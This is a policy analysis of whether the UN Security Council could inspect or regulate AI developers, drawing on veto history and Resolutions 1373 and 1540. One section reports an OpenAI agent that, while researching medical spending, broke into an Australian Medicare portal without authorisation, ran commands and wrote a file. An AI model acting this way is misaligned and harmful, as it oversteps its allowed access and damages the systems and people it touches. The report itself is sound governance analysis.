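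China's share also depends on the unit. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses the same Epoch AI data, puts it at around 11% when measured by the electricity the chips draw. The unit probably matters because Chinese chips are less efficient. Based on the table's figures, Horinger gets less than half as much computing from each megawatt as Colossus 2 does.

OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their computing power, so the cloud company has the hardware and the developer has the code and the training records. An inspectorate investigating a training run would need access to both companies. The rental agreements are secret, so Epoch AI often cannot tell who is using a data centre or how much of it they use.

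### Shared control in the Gulf and Malaysia

American companies often build data centres abroad (Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip ownership), and some of the largest new projects mix American and foreign control. For example, G42, a company backed by the Emirati state, is building Stargate UAE in Abu Dhabi with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and Japan's SoftBank, under a deal that President Trump brokered (Gulf Today's *UAE to build the world's largest set of AI data centres* (2025)).

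Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* projects that the first 200 megawatts will be running in December 2026 and a full gigawatt in early 2028. The site would then have about 2 million H100-equivalents, more than Colossus 2 has now. These dates are uncertain because the latest satellite image, from November 2025, shows only two partly finished buildings. Iran's military has also publicly threatened the site, as Phillips-Robins and colleagues note.

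If the project goes ahead, the building will be in the United Arab Emirates and an Emirati company will probably own the chips. The United States will still have strong influence over the site, because OpenAI will be using it and because Nvidia needs American permission to export its best chips there. The Emirati government seems unlikely to let inspectors examine OpenAI's work against Washington's wishes, whatever its legal powers.

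Chinese companies are also among the foreign users of computing power in Malaysia. ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, is working with a cloud provider to install about 36,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips there, according to The Online Citizen's *ByteDance deploying 36,000 Nvidia B200 chips in Malaysia* (2026). Epoch AI explains that American export controls generally allow Chinese customers to rent computing power outside China, subject to some restrictions. Oracle and other American companies were also expanding in Malaysia in 2025, the Taipei Times (2025) reported. Malaysia has no Security Council veto, but the computing power there may be serving developers in the United States and China, which do.

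### The chipmakers and their suppliers

American companies design most of the leading AI chips but manufacture very few of them. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of them, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. TSMC depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the high-bandwidth memory that feeds data to the processors, and Japanese companies supply much of the specialised equipment and chemicals. Epoch AI's *FAQ* on chip components lists the main bottlenecks as advanced wafer production, the packaging that joins chips to memory, and the memory itself.

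China is trying to make its own chips, but Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

None of these supplier governments has a veto. The Netherlands, South Korea and Japan are ordinary UN members, and Taiwan is not a member. China claims Taiwan as its territory and would probably not let the Council treat it as a separate state.

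The suppliers could withhold machines, memory or chips, which could slow a developer down far more than a UN report could. Inspectors could also learn from the suppliers' records where chips were first sent, but not whether an American company had used them to train a forbidden model.

### How far the premise holds

American and Chinese companies develop most frontier AI, and the United States has a much larger share than China. It has about seven times as much computing power as China when counted by location, and more than ten times as much when counted by recorded ownership. A Council that could inspect China but not the United States would still miss most of the frontier, so the argument depends mainly on the American veto. China's veto matters because its developers are the strongest outside the United States.

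Britain and France, which also have vetoes, strengthen the argument. Neither has much of the world's computing power, but Google DeepMind has its headquarters in Britain and Mistral in France, so four of the five permanent members have an advanced AI developer to protect. Countries without a veto do very little frontier development. The premise that the United States and China control the most advanced AI is weakest for data centres, since perhaps a sixth of the computing power is outside both countries. Whether the Council could reach any of it is a separate question.

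These shares could change quickly. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, about 70% of the capacity running at the end of a year was added that year, so a few years of building elsewhere could shift much of the total to other countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues found that construction speed matters most to the value of a new data centre, and a typical project takes about 22 months in the United Arab Emirates, 24 in the United States and 42 in Germany. In their model, a one-year delay would drop the United States from second to fifth among the ten countries they compared, behind the Emirates, Finland, Canada and India.

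Under current construction plans, the five largest data centres expected by 2028 are all in the United States, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The biggest, a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, would draw nearly twice as much power as Colossus 2 does today.

### Open-weight models

The premise could also weaken without anyone building a large data centre abroad, because some developers publish their models' weights. ThePrint reports that Chinese companies in particular have made their models freely available for others to use and modify. In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones.

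Publishing a model's weights spreads its use more than the ability to build the next one. A university in Kenya can download a Chinese model, but it cannot train a better one from scratch without a huge number of chips. A model four months behind is also no longer among the most advanced, so the premise of American and Chinese control strictly still holds, however widely people copy that model.

But the usual reason to inspect AI is that a model can do something dangerous, such as help someone make a biological weapon, and that ability remains just as dangerous when a better model appears. If a closed American model acquired it in January, an open-weight model might have it by May. Inspectors in the United States could then confirm that the original developer was guarding its weights properly while other people ran a comparable model on undeclared servers.

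Smaller models would make those servers harder to find. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model, matches SpaceXAI's Grok 4 on several benchmarks with nearly 90 times fewer weights. Its developers achieved this largely by selecting and cleaning the training data. OLMo may not match Grok 4 on other tasks, and the lag for the most dangerous abilities could be longer than four months. But even twice that lag would be shorter than the nearly nine months between Washington's invitation to the 1540 Committee and the committee's visit.

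## Could the Council inspect AI developers in smaller countries?

Perhaps a sixth of the world's AI computing power is outside the United States and China, mostly in countries without a veto. Those countries could not block a Chapter VII decision ordering them to admit inspectors, but any permanent member could use or threaten its veto to shield them, making it a "protecting permanent member". In the past decade, such protection has ended or blocked UN bodies with much weaker powers than an AI inspectorate would need.

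### How vetoes protect other countries

The table shows five vetoed drafts that would have kept a UN body working on Syria, North Korea or Iran. Votes appear in the order for, against, abstaining.

| Date | Body | Proposed extension | Vote | Vetoed by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2017 | Joint Investigative Mechanism (Syria) | One year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
| 16 November 2017 | Joint Investigative Mechanism (Syria) | One year | 11–2–2 | Russia |
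| 17 November 2017 | Joint Investigative Mechanism (Syria) | 30 days | 12–2–1 | Russia |
| 28 March 2024 | Panel of Experts on North Korea | To April 2025 | 13–1–1 | Russia |
| 17 September 2026 | Panel of Experts on Iran | One year | 11–2–2 | Russia and China |

In October 2017 the Joint Investigative Mechanism, which Russia had helped to create, was about to report on a chemical attack in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. Russia wanted the Council to read the report, due in two days, before voting on whether to extend the mechanism. Britain objected that this would make the mechanism's survival depend on its findings, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Renew Mandate of Joint Investigative Mechanism*. The vote went ahead, and Russia vetoed the extension for the first time.

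In November Russia focused on the investigators' methods, and it had a point, because they had not visited the sites of the attacks. China attributed this to security and the time that had passed. Russia's own draft would have asked for teams to visit Khan Shaykhun and a Syrian airbase, but only four members voted for it. The British ambassador said that Russia would not accept any investigation that blamed its Syrian ally, as the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt 2 Draft Resolutions on Extending Mandate* records.

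The vote on 17 November suggests that the methods were not Russia's only concern. With the mandate due to expire at midnight, Japan proposed a 30-day extension, during which the UN Secretary-General would suggest changes to the mechanism's structure and methods. Russia vetoed that too, saying that the Council had to correct the flaws before any extension (United Nations' *Security Council Fails for Fourth Time to Renew Mandate of Joint Mechanism* (2017)). In April 2018, Russia also vetoed an American draft to create a replacement.

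In the North Korean case, Russia was probably protecting itself as well. The Council had renewed the panel unanimously for fourteen years before Russia vetoed the renewal and China abstained. The United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Extend Mandate for Expert Panel Assisting Sanctions Committee* reports that the American delegate said the panel had begun in the past year to report Russia's own violations of the sanctions. South Korea accused Russia of taking North Korean munitions and missiles for its war in Ukraine, and its delegate compared the veto to "destroying a CCTV to avoid being caught red-handed". Russia replied that the panel was biased and the sanctions were out of date.

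The dispute over Iran was partly about whether the sanctions were in force. They had returned in September 2025 through snapback, but Russia and China maintained that this was illegal, so a panel would have nothing to monitor. The United States answered that the experts would have exposed prohibited cooperation between Iran and its partners. Mike Waltz, the American ambassador, later said that Russia had sent Iran fighter aircraft and armoured vehicles in late 2025, according to JNS's *Waltz blasts Russia, China for killing Iran snapback sanctions panel*.

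Russia and China had little to lose by vetoing the Iran panel, because the experts the Secretary-General proposed were never approved and the panel never started work. Newsday's *Russia and China veto US proposal for UN experts to keep monitoring* (2026) quotes an American diplomat who complained that expert appointments for Yemen and the Central African Republic had also been delayed or refused. Since sanctions committees work by consensus, a permanent member can hold up the experts without a public veto.

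Most of these accounts of Russia's motives come from its rivals. The timing supports them in the North Korean case, where Russia turned against the panel after the panel had begun to report on Russia. The Syrian case is less clear, because Russia voted to renew the mechanism in November 2016, after the mechanism had blamed Syrian government forces for chlorine attacks. An AI inspectorate that needed yearly renewal would still be at risk whenever its findings embarrassed a permanent member.

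### Monitoring without the Council

Governments can still monitor a protected country if they do it outside the UN. In October 2024 the United States, South Korea, Japan and eight partners set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) to take over the North Korea panel's work. 38 North's *The New Face of North Korean Sanctions Monitoring* (2025) describes it as a voluntary group. Russia and China are not members, so they cannot block its reports.

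MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026), published in September, covers North Koreans working abroad in breach of sanctions. The team drew on its members' own information and on public sources, and warned 35 countries before publishing. In October, its member states and the European Union issued a joint statement that cited the findings and welcomed new American, Australian and European sanctions on North Korea (The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026)).

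A similar team could follow shipments of AI chips, study satellite images and publish what it found. But the MSMT's estimates of the number of workers range from 35,600 to 101,280. Finding out from a distance what a laboratory had trained its models to do would be harder than counting workers, so inspectors would have to get inside the laboratory.

### Could AI be a threat to the peace?

To use Chapter VII against an AI developer, the Council would most likely have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39 of the Charter. The Charter does not define the phrase, and the Council has read it broadly. In 2014, it found that the Ebola outbreak in West Africa was a threat to the peace. Article 39 would therefore be a fairly low legal barrier to inspecting an AI developer if nine members voted for the inspection and no permanent member voted against it.

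Sponsors would still need an argument that did not also apply to the permanent members. They could hardly call a very large training run a threat to the peace in itself, because American companies carry out the largest ones. They would have a better case against a particular act, such as helping to make a biological weapon, attacking another country's power grid, or losing control of an AI system that then did either. But evidence of such an act might be hard to get without an inspection.

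### Five hypothetical cases

#### A data centre in the Gulf

Suppose several governments suspect that someone is training a dangerous model on American-owned chips in a data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If the developer is an American company such as OpenAI, the United States would almost certainly object, because the inspectors would be examining that company's secrets. If the developer is Chinese, the United States might welcome an inspection, but China could veto it.

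The sponsors could make a reasonable case under Article 39 if they had evidence of a planned attack, but not if they knew only that the site was very large. The Emirati government could open the building, and inspectors could count the chips and measure their electricity use. But the training records might be in California, where the inspectors would need American cooperation. The United States would also need the Council less than other countries would, because it could make inspection a condition of exporting more chips to the Emirates.

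#### A laboratory in South Korea

South Korea is an American ally that hosts American troops, so the United States would probably veto an order to inspect a South Korean laboratory unless South Korea's government agreed to it. The Article 39 argument would also be weak if the laboratory belonged to an ordinary company and had harmed no one abroad.

But inspectors would have a good chance of getting in. In 2004 South Korea admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. It cooperated with the IAEA, whose board expressed serious concern but did not refer the case to the Security Council. A South Korean government facing suspicion over AI might likewise invite inspectors in to clear its name, and the Council would then not need to order an inspection.

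#### A laboratory in Israel

After Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, the Council unanimously called on it to place its own nuclear facilities, including those in its secret programme, under IAEA inspection. The resolution, which the United States voted for, was a request rather than a Chapter VII order. Israel has never complied in full, and the Council has never punished it for refusing.

The United States would be very unlikely to go further over AI. When Russia was criticised for its North Korea veto in March 2024, its delegate replied that the United States had used four vetoes in five months to protect Israel. Israel's neighbours could make a stronger Article 39 argument than South Korea's could, particularly if the laboratory worked for the armed forces during a war. But the United States could veto the resolution however strong the argument, and Israel would probably turn inspectors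 away even if it passed.

#### A laboratory in India

Russia, France or the United States could veto an inspection of India, even if China, India's rival in a long border dispute, supported it. No permanent member has a defence treaty with India, as the United States has with South Korea, but these three all sell India weapons and want its friendship. The Soviet Union repeatedly used its veto to protect India during the 1971 war with Pakistan.

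The Council's response to India's nuclear tests in 1998 is probably the best guide. All fifteen members called on India and Pakistan to stop developing nuclear weapons, but the Council did not act under Chapter VII and sent no inspectors. India rejected the resolution and kept its weapons. An AI laboratory in India would be less alarming than nuclear tests unless it had already caused serious harm, and inspectors could enter it only if India let them.

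#### A programme in North Korea

North Korea is the easiest of these cases under Article 39. The Council has repeatedly found its weapons programmes to be a threat to the peace, and could presumably treat an AI programme that supported them in the same way. It would not need a new resolution to ban the supply of AI chips, because UN sanctions since 2017 have prohibited exports of industrial machinery to North Korea under customs categories that include computers and chips.

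Russia would be the most likely to object to inspectors in North Korea, and China might join it. Even if both abstained, the inspectors would still need North Korea to let them in. It expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2009 and has nuclear weapons to deter anyone from forcing it to take them back. In September 2026 its foreign ministry said that its dealings with other countries "cannot be subject to interference or investigation of a third party" (The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026)).

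Iran has kept inspectors out even though it has no nuclear weapons. MacIntosh complained in *Despite these vetoes of the Panel of Experts' mandate, UN sanctions*, a British statement of October 2026, that Iran had denied inspectors access to key facilities. Even after American and Israeli air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, the IAEA could not establish where Iran's enriched uranium was. Iraq let inspectors in under the threat of war in 2002, but Iran has not done so since it was attacked.

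Inspectors would have the best chance of entering South Korea, where an order is unlikely and perhaps unnecessary, and the worst chance of entering North Korea, where the legal case for an order is strongest.

### How many countries have no protector?

The Council can impose inspections on a country only if none of the five permanent members vetoes the resolution. Even a country with no formal alliances may be protected by a veto. Switzerland, for example, is neutral, and its universities have trained an open language model on a national supercomputer. At least one of the United States, Britain and France would very likely veto a resolution ordering inspectors into a Swiss university.

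The United States, Britain or France would probably veto inspections in Canada, Japan, Australia and most of Europe. Malaysia is not an ally of the United States or China, but its data centres serve companies from both countries, so either government might veto inspections there. The Council probably could not inspect developers in Taiwan either, because China claims the island.

This leaves mostly poor or isolated countries. In recent years the permanent members have agreed on sanctions for Haiti and South Sudan, for instance, but neither has a frontier AI developer. The Council could therefore realistically inspect probably almost no frontier AI today.

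That could change, because protection depends on a government's interests at the time. Russia shielded Syria for years but agreed to inspectors in 2013, when the alternative was American bombing. The United States might stop protecting a partner that was leaking chips to China, and China might stop protecting a country whose AI endangered Chinese cities. But an inspection system that depended on such changes would not be reliable.

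### Is it fair to inspect only countries without a veto?

If the Council did start inspecting AI developers, its inspectors would go to countries with few of the most capable models, while the countries with the best models stayed exempt. The government of an inspected country could fairly ask why its small laboratory was a threat to the peace and a far larger American one was not.

Governments already make this complaint about nuclear weapons. At a General Assembly meeting in October 2026, Iran's envoy contrasted the decades of IAEA monitoring in his country with international support for nuclear-armed Israel, according to *Iran Accuses US and Allies of Politicizing UN Security Council*, a report by Al-Ahed News, an outlet close to Hezbollah. He had an obvious interest in changing the subject, but the unequal treatment is real. Such treatment would be harder to defend for AI, because Iran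 promised in a treaty not to build nuclear weapons and to accept inspection, while most countries have made no comparable promise about AI.

The objection is also commercial. Inspectors from the leading countries might learn the trade secrets of smaller competitors, whose governments would learn nothing in return. Allegations that American intelligence used UNSCOM to spy on Iraq would make promises of confidentiality harder to believe.

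This resentment could decide a vote. Even if all five permanent members supported an inspection, they would need four of the ten elected members to reach the nine votes a resolution requires. Seven elected members could therefore defeat it by abstaining, and many of them would come from regions where inspections were likely to happen.

The main reply to the fairness objection is that unequal inspection can still make everyone safer. Suppose that five developers in the United States and China and one elsewhere each have an independent 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and that inspection halves a developer's risk. Inspecting only the one elsewhere would lower the chance of at least one disaster that year from about 5.9% to 5.4%. If dangerous capabilities spread until twenty developers elsewhere had them, inspecting those twenty would lower it from about 22.2% to 14.0%, with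 the American and Chinese companies still exempt.

These figures are only an illustration, but they show why the reply becomes stronger as AI spreads and how much it depends on inspectors reaching the new developers. If permanent members shielded eighteen of the twenty from inspection, the total risk would fall only from 22.2% to 21.4%. People in the two inspected countries would still benefit from the lower risk, but they would have good reason to ask why the other eighteen were exempt.

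The reply would be more convincing if the permanent members all wanted to keep dangerous AI from spreading. The United States and the Soviet Union reached a similar view about nuclear weapons in the 1960s, and together they persuaded most other countries to accept inspections that the two powers did not accept themselves. But those countries agreed by treaty and got promises in return, including help with civilian nuclear power. A Council order would offer the inspected countries nothing in return unless its sponsors added something. It would also give a government that wanted to avoid inspection a reason to find a protector first, perhaps by renting its data centres to an American or Chinese company.

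## Could the Council act against non-state actors that misuse AI?

The Council can order every country to control the people and companies on its own territory, instead of sending inspectors to one country. Such an order also applies to the permanent members, which partly addresses the complaint about unequal treatment. However, the permanent members still decide what the order contains, and any of them can veto a penalty for breaking it.

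The Council first made general law of this kind after the attacks of 11 September 2001. *2001 Security Council Resolution 1373 on Threats to International Peace and Security* (2001) ordered all states to criminalise the financing of terrorism, deny terrorists safe haven, freeze their assets and help one another with prosecutions. The Council adopted it unanimously seventeen days after the attacks, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Unanimously Adopts Wide-Ranging Anti-Terrorism Resolution* (2001). Earlier Chapter VII decisions had mostly dealt with a particular country or conflict, but Resolution 1373 names no country and has no expiry date.

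### What Resolution 1540 requires

The Council did the same for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in April 2004. The UN Security Council's *2004 United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540* (2004) begins with a finding that the spread of these weapons threatens international peace. It then places three main duties on all states under Chapter VII:

1. They must not support non-state actors that try to make, acquire, move or use such weapons.
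2. They must adopt and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to do these things, or to attempt, assist or finance them.
3. They must control the weapons and related materials at home. That means keeping account of them, guarding them, policing borders against smugglers and controlling exports.

The third duty is the most demanding, because a state needs guards, customs officers and licensing staff, as well as laws, to carry it out. But the resolution requires only "appropriate effective" measures and sets no standard for them, so each government largely decides what is enough.

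This resolution defines a non-state actor as an individual or entity "not acting under the lawful authority of any State" in the activity concerned. The definition covers a terrorist who builds a nuclear device but not an engineer who builds one in a government weapons laboratory.

Under paragraph 5, nothing in the resolution may alter the rights and obligations of parties to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention or the Biological Weapons Convention, or the responsibilities of the IAEA and the OPCW. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states therefore kept their position under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, other countries kept their right to civilian nuclear technology, and neither agency gained new inspection powers.

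The Council also set up the 1540 Committee and called on states to send it a first report within six months. The Committee has visited permanent members only by invitation. By November 2025, 185 states had reported and eight had not, according to the Committee's *Briefing to the Security Council by the Chair* (2025). The count was still 185 in March 2026, according to Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2026). The Council used the word "decides" for the three main duties but only "calls upon" states to report, so the eight have probably not broken a binding order.

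### Why the permanent members agreed

The United States drafted Resolution 1540 and discussed it with the other permanent members for months before the elected members saw it. *Security Council Resolution 1540* (Datan, 2005) describes how an initiative mainly about countering proliferation became a narrower code of conduct that all five permanent members could accept. Other countries still resisted it, according to Reaching Critical Will's *UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, and the Council held an open debate six days before the unanimous vote.

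The permanent members gave up very little under Resolution 1540. Their arsenals belong to states, so the rules on non-state actors do not apply to them, and paragraph 5 removed any doubt about this. The permanent members already had export controls and guarded their weapons. They also have permanent seats on the committee that reads states' compliance reports.

In return, every other government had to act against smugglers. The Stimson Center's *The Implementation of UN Security Council Resolution 1540* traces the resolution partly to concern about private manufacturers, shippers and brokers supplying weapons-related goods and knowledge. Less than three months before the vote, the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had confessed to selling nuclear technology abroad. His network had used private workshops and shipping companies in several countries.

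The United States and China might make a similar bargain over AI, since both would like to keep it from terrorists without giving up their own programmes. In September 2026 all fifteen Council members agreed on a press statement that called for an effective system to counter terrorists' use of AI and other new technologies, according to The Siasat Daily's *United Nations calls for adopting AI to counter terrorists* (2026). But a press statement is not binding, and is much easier to agree on than a list of duties.

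The American government has also been hostile to international rules on AI. The Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI* quotes Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, who told a UN meeting in 2025 that his government rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI". Washington might see even a resolution that left regulation to national governments as a first step towards centralised control.

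### What an AI version could say

Nicolini argues in *Reassessing Non-Proliferation in the Age of Autonomous Systems* that Resolution 1540 does not account for intangible AI technologies with both civilian and military uses. But the resolution could cover some of them, because its definition of "related materials" includes technology on national control lists that could be used to design a weapon of mass destruction. A government that listed the weights of an AI model with that capability might therefore have to guard them.

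But the resolution does not oblige any state to list AI models. The gap Nicolini describes exists in practice. The United States issued a rule in January 2025 controlling exports of the weights of the most advanced closed models, then withdrew it in May before companies had to comply.

The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* (2026) proposes that the Council adapt its existing tools. It recommends regular briefings on AI, more use of expert bodies to monitor violations involving technology, and a clearer account of when AI counts as a threat to the peace. It presents this as more realistic than a new Council body on AI, for which the permanent members lack the necessary consensus.

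A more ambitious resolution could adapt 1540 clause by clause. The table gives a hypothetical version, with one clause borrowed from Resolution 1373.

| Clause | Existing resolution | Possible AI equivalent | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to the peace | The spread of weapons of mass destruction | Non-state actors using AI to build such weapons or attack essential services | Separating these acts from ordinary crime |
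| Support | No support for non-state actors seeking the weapons | No computing power, models or training for groups planning such acts | Cloud companies may not know what their customers are doing |
| Criminal law | Laws against making, holding or using the weapons | Laws against using AI for such acts or stealing the weights of dangerous models | Many of these acts are already crimes |
| Domestic controls | Accounting, guarding, border and export controls | Secure weights, tests before release, containment of agents in training | Nobody can recall weights after publication |
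| Early warning (from 1373) | States warn one another of terrorist acts | States warn one another when an AI system breaks into foreign networks | The company has to notice and report it first |
| Existing rights | Three weapons treaties stay unchanged | Military AI and later AI treaties stay outside the resolution | This exempts some of the most dangerous uses |
| Reporting | First report within six months | First report within six months, then one a year | Nobody visits to check the report |

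The first clause should be fairly easy to agree on, because a finding about terrorists and other non-state attackers would not accuse any permanent member. The clause on domestic controls would be the hardest to negotiate. A duty to test models before publishing their weights would fall heavily on Chinese companies, which have released many open-weight models, and China could veto it. The permanent members would probably settle on requiring "appropriate effective" tests, and each would then define that phrase for its own companies.

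### Would AI companies count as non-state actors?

A private AI company is plainly an "entity", so it counts as a non-state actor unless it acts under a state's lawful authority. The Stimson Center counts manufacturers and brokers as non-state actors, which suggests that a registered business can be one. A contractor that builds missiles for the American government, however, has that government's authority for the work. The same company could therefore be a non-state actor in one activity and not in another.

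On this reading, OpenAI would be acting under lawful authority when it carried out a contract for the US military, but probably not when it trained a commercial model on its own initiative. The US government could change that by licensing the training. If an AI resolution banned non-state actors from developing a dangerous kind of model, the United States and China could exempt their own companies by authorising them.

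The definition of a non-state actor matters less for domestic controls, because Resolution 1540 requires states to secure dangerous materials whoever holds them. An AI resolution worded in the same way would oblige the United States to make its companies protect their model weights, whether or not the companies were licensed. This could be the AI resolution's most useful effect on frontier developers. But the United States and China would each check their own companies, and no outside inspector would see whether the checks were done properly.

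### A terrorist group with an open-weight model

Suppose a terrorist group downloads an open-weight model, removes its safeguards and uses it to plan a biological weapon. Existing Council resolutions already cover much of this. Resolution 1540 requires every state to make the attempt a crime, whatever software the group uses, and Resolution 1373 requires every state to deny the group money and shelter. The group would also need pathogens and equipment, and states must already control some of these. Those controls may stop more plots than any rule about AI, because a model cannot supply the materials.

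An AI resolution could require states to impose two new duties. Cloud companies would have to check who is renting large amounts of computing power, although a group with a few servers of its own would avoid this. Developers would have to test a model for weapons knowledge before publishing it. The test would have to come first because the ban on assisting non-state actors would rarely apply to a developer afterwards. Criminal law usually requires an accomplice to know about the crime, and a company that publishes a model for everyone does not know what one group will do with it.

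UN officials treat terrorists' use of AI as a present danger. In August 2026, one told the Council that terrorist groups were exploiting advances in the technology (United Nations, 2026). China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has listed incitement, recruitment, financing and attacks as terrorist uses of AI and other new technologies. The list does not include designing weapons of mass destruction, which would be the best reason for a binding resolution.

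### A criminal group running AI agents

A gang might instead use AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little supervision, to break into companies' systems and demand ransoms. Resolution 1540 would not apply because no weapon of mass destruction is involved, and Resolution 1373 covers terrorism rather than crime for profit. Resolution 1373 does not define terrorism, so the Council could stretch it to cover such gangs, but governments that already call their political opponents terrorists would welcome the extra freedom to do so.

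States have a treaty for this problem, the UN Convention on Cybercrime, which opened for signature in 2025, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. The treaty binds only the countries that join, so a gang could move to one that hasn't joined. A Council resolution would bind that country too, and the duties in Resolution 1373 to deny safe haven and share evidence would be a good model.

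The new duty would be hard to enforce against a government that protected the gang. Western governments have long accused Russia of tolerating ransomware groups that attack foreigners. If Russia ignored the duty, it could veto any sanctions. The threat of sanctions would be more credible against a weak state that no permanent member protected, but such a state might have a greater need for police training.

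### The OpenAI agent in Australia

In June 2026 an AI agent broke into an Australian government website without any criminal or terrorist directing it. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, describes an internal OpenAI agent that lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. The agent's task was to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one health agency, it turned to a statistics portal for Medicare, the national health insurance system.

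The agent found a way to run commands on the server through its public interface without a password. It read parts of the internal program files and settings, got a list of files, and created a small test file. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient records or personal information.

This happened early on 19 June, Australian time. OpenAI's security team had documented it by 12 August, but the company did not notify the government until 10 September, when it emailed a public inbox for security tips. Staff saw the message the next day and took the portal offline on 15 September.

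At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised for the company's response, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also agreed Australia might never have discovered the breach without the company's email. By then OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations worldwide about incidents involving its agents.

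Neither of the Council's existing resolutions covers such an accident. If an AI resolution used 1540's definition, OpenAI would probably count as a non-state actor here, because even if the American government had authorised the training, the agent would still have had no lawful authority to enter an Australian server. But a duty to criminalise break-ins would add little, because Australia and the United States already have laws against hacking. Those laws are mainly aimed at people who hack on purpose, and Australian officials were still considering whether the breach had violated any of them.

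Early warning would have helped more. If the United States had required OpenAI to notify affected governments within three days of discovering a breach, Australia would have known by mid-August, almost four weeks sooner. Even then, Australia would not have known in June, because OpenAI found the breach only when it reviewed billions of past runs. Companies would also need to monitor their agents during training, which is a matter for domestic controls.

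Australia would still have needed OpenAI's cooperation to learn why the agent behaved as it did. Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, could check OpenAI's account against its own server logs, but the records of the training run belonged to OpenAI. A resolution modelled on Resolution 1540 would give Australian officials no right to examine them.

Australia may achieve more through its own laws than through the Council. Its government was considering mandatory reporting of AI incidents, which OpenAI said it would welcome, and planned AI safety legislation for 2027. OpenAI has business to protect in Australia, so it has a reason to obey even if the Council never acts. A poorer country with a smaller market would have less influence over the company and would benefit more from a duty that the United States had to enforce.

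### Should the Council make laws at all?

Many governments think the Council should respond to particular crises and leave general law to treaties, which bind only the states that accept them. During the 2004 debate on Resolution 1540, India, which was not on the Council, warned that law-making by the Council could upset its balance with the General Assembly. Pakistan voted for the resolution but said the Council could not legislate for the world. These critics had a point about fairness, because fifteen governments wrote rules for everyone and five of them could veto any rule they disliked.

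The Charter gives the Council a reasonable defence. It does not require a threat to the peace to come from one country, and Article 41 does not limit the Council to the measures it lists. Governments have also largely accepted the results. Pakistan passed an export-control law later in 2004, and India passed a law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005, though both had other reasons to do so.

The objection is stronger for AI. When the Council adopted Resolution 1540, most countries had already joined treaties against chemical and biological weapons and against the spread of nuclear ones. The Council was mainly extending accepted prohibitions to non-state actors. No comparable treaty defines which AI models are too dangerous to publish, so the Council would be writing the basic rule itself. Its members could reduce the problem by starting with acts that almost every government already condemns,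 such as helping a terrorist build a biological weapon.

Mistakes would also be hard to correct. A state can withdraw from most treaties but not from a Council order, and a permanent member could veto the repeal of a bad rule. An expiry date would remove the need for repeal, but a permanent member could then end a good rule by vetoing its renewal. A sensible compromise might be to make the core criminal law permanent and have the technical rules expire after a few years.

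The General Assembly is the obvious alternative. In August 2025 it created a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on AI governance. Every country has a vote there, but the Assembly cannot order a government to regulate its companies.

### Would states comply?

States were slow to report under Resolution 1540. Only about 50 met the first deadline in October 2004, and some 120 had reported by June 2005, according to the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. Reaching the total of 185 took much longer. Even a complete set of reports would not prove compliance, because a government may describe steps it only intends to take. By November 2025, just 39 states had submitted voluntary plans for carrying out the resolution.

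The committee has little capacity to press them. Its expert group should have nine members but had six in March 2026, when the committee also lacked a chair. The experts' proposals need the committee's approval, and a single objection can block them. The United States complained in November 2025 that one member had kept the experts from attending regional meetings, while Russia insisted that they work under the committee's strict direction.

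Weak governments do get some help carrying out Resolution 1540. Forty-six states and twenty international organisations have offered assistance, and the resolution's committee matches their offers with requests, although it received only five new requests in 2025. Even an imperfect law can be useful when police catch a smuggler they might otherwise have to release. An AI resolution could give prosecutors the same basis for action in countries whose governments had never considered the misuse of AI.

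Patchy compliance worldwide would matter less for frontier developers, because only a few countries have any. The United States and China have enough officials and technical experts to enforce strict rules. But they could also file a seemingly complete report on time that describes demanding controls and leaves out their most important laboratories.

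## What could the Council add if the United States and China agreed to inspection?

A government can leave its most important laboratory out of a report to the UN, but the laboratory would be harder to hide if the government's main rival had inspectors in the country. The United States and China could agree by treaty to inspect each other, and would need the Security Council only if they wanted their agreement to bind all other countries. So far they have agreed to talk about AI, but not to inspection.

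### What the two governments have told the Council

The Council has held at least one formal meeting on AI every year since 2023. At the first, in July 2023, China warned that AI should not become a "runaway horse", and the United States warned against using it to censor or repress people, according to Arab News. UN Secretary-General António Guterres welcomed calls for a new UN body on AI and named the IAEA, which carries out inspections, as one possible model. Antony Blinken, then US Secretary of State, chaired another meeting in December 2024, a month before President Biden left office.

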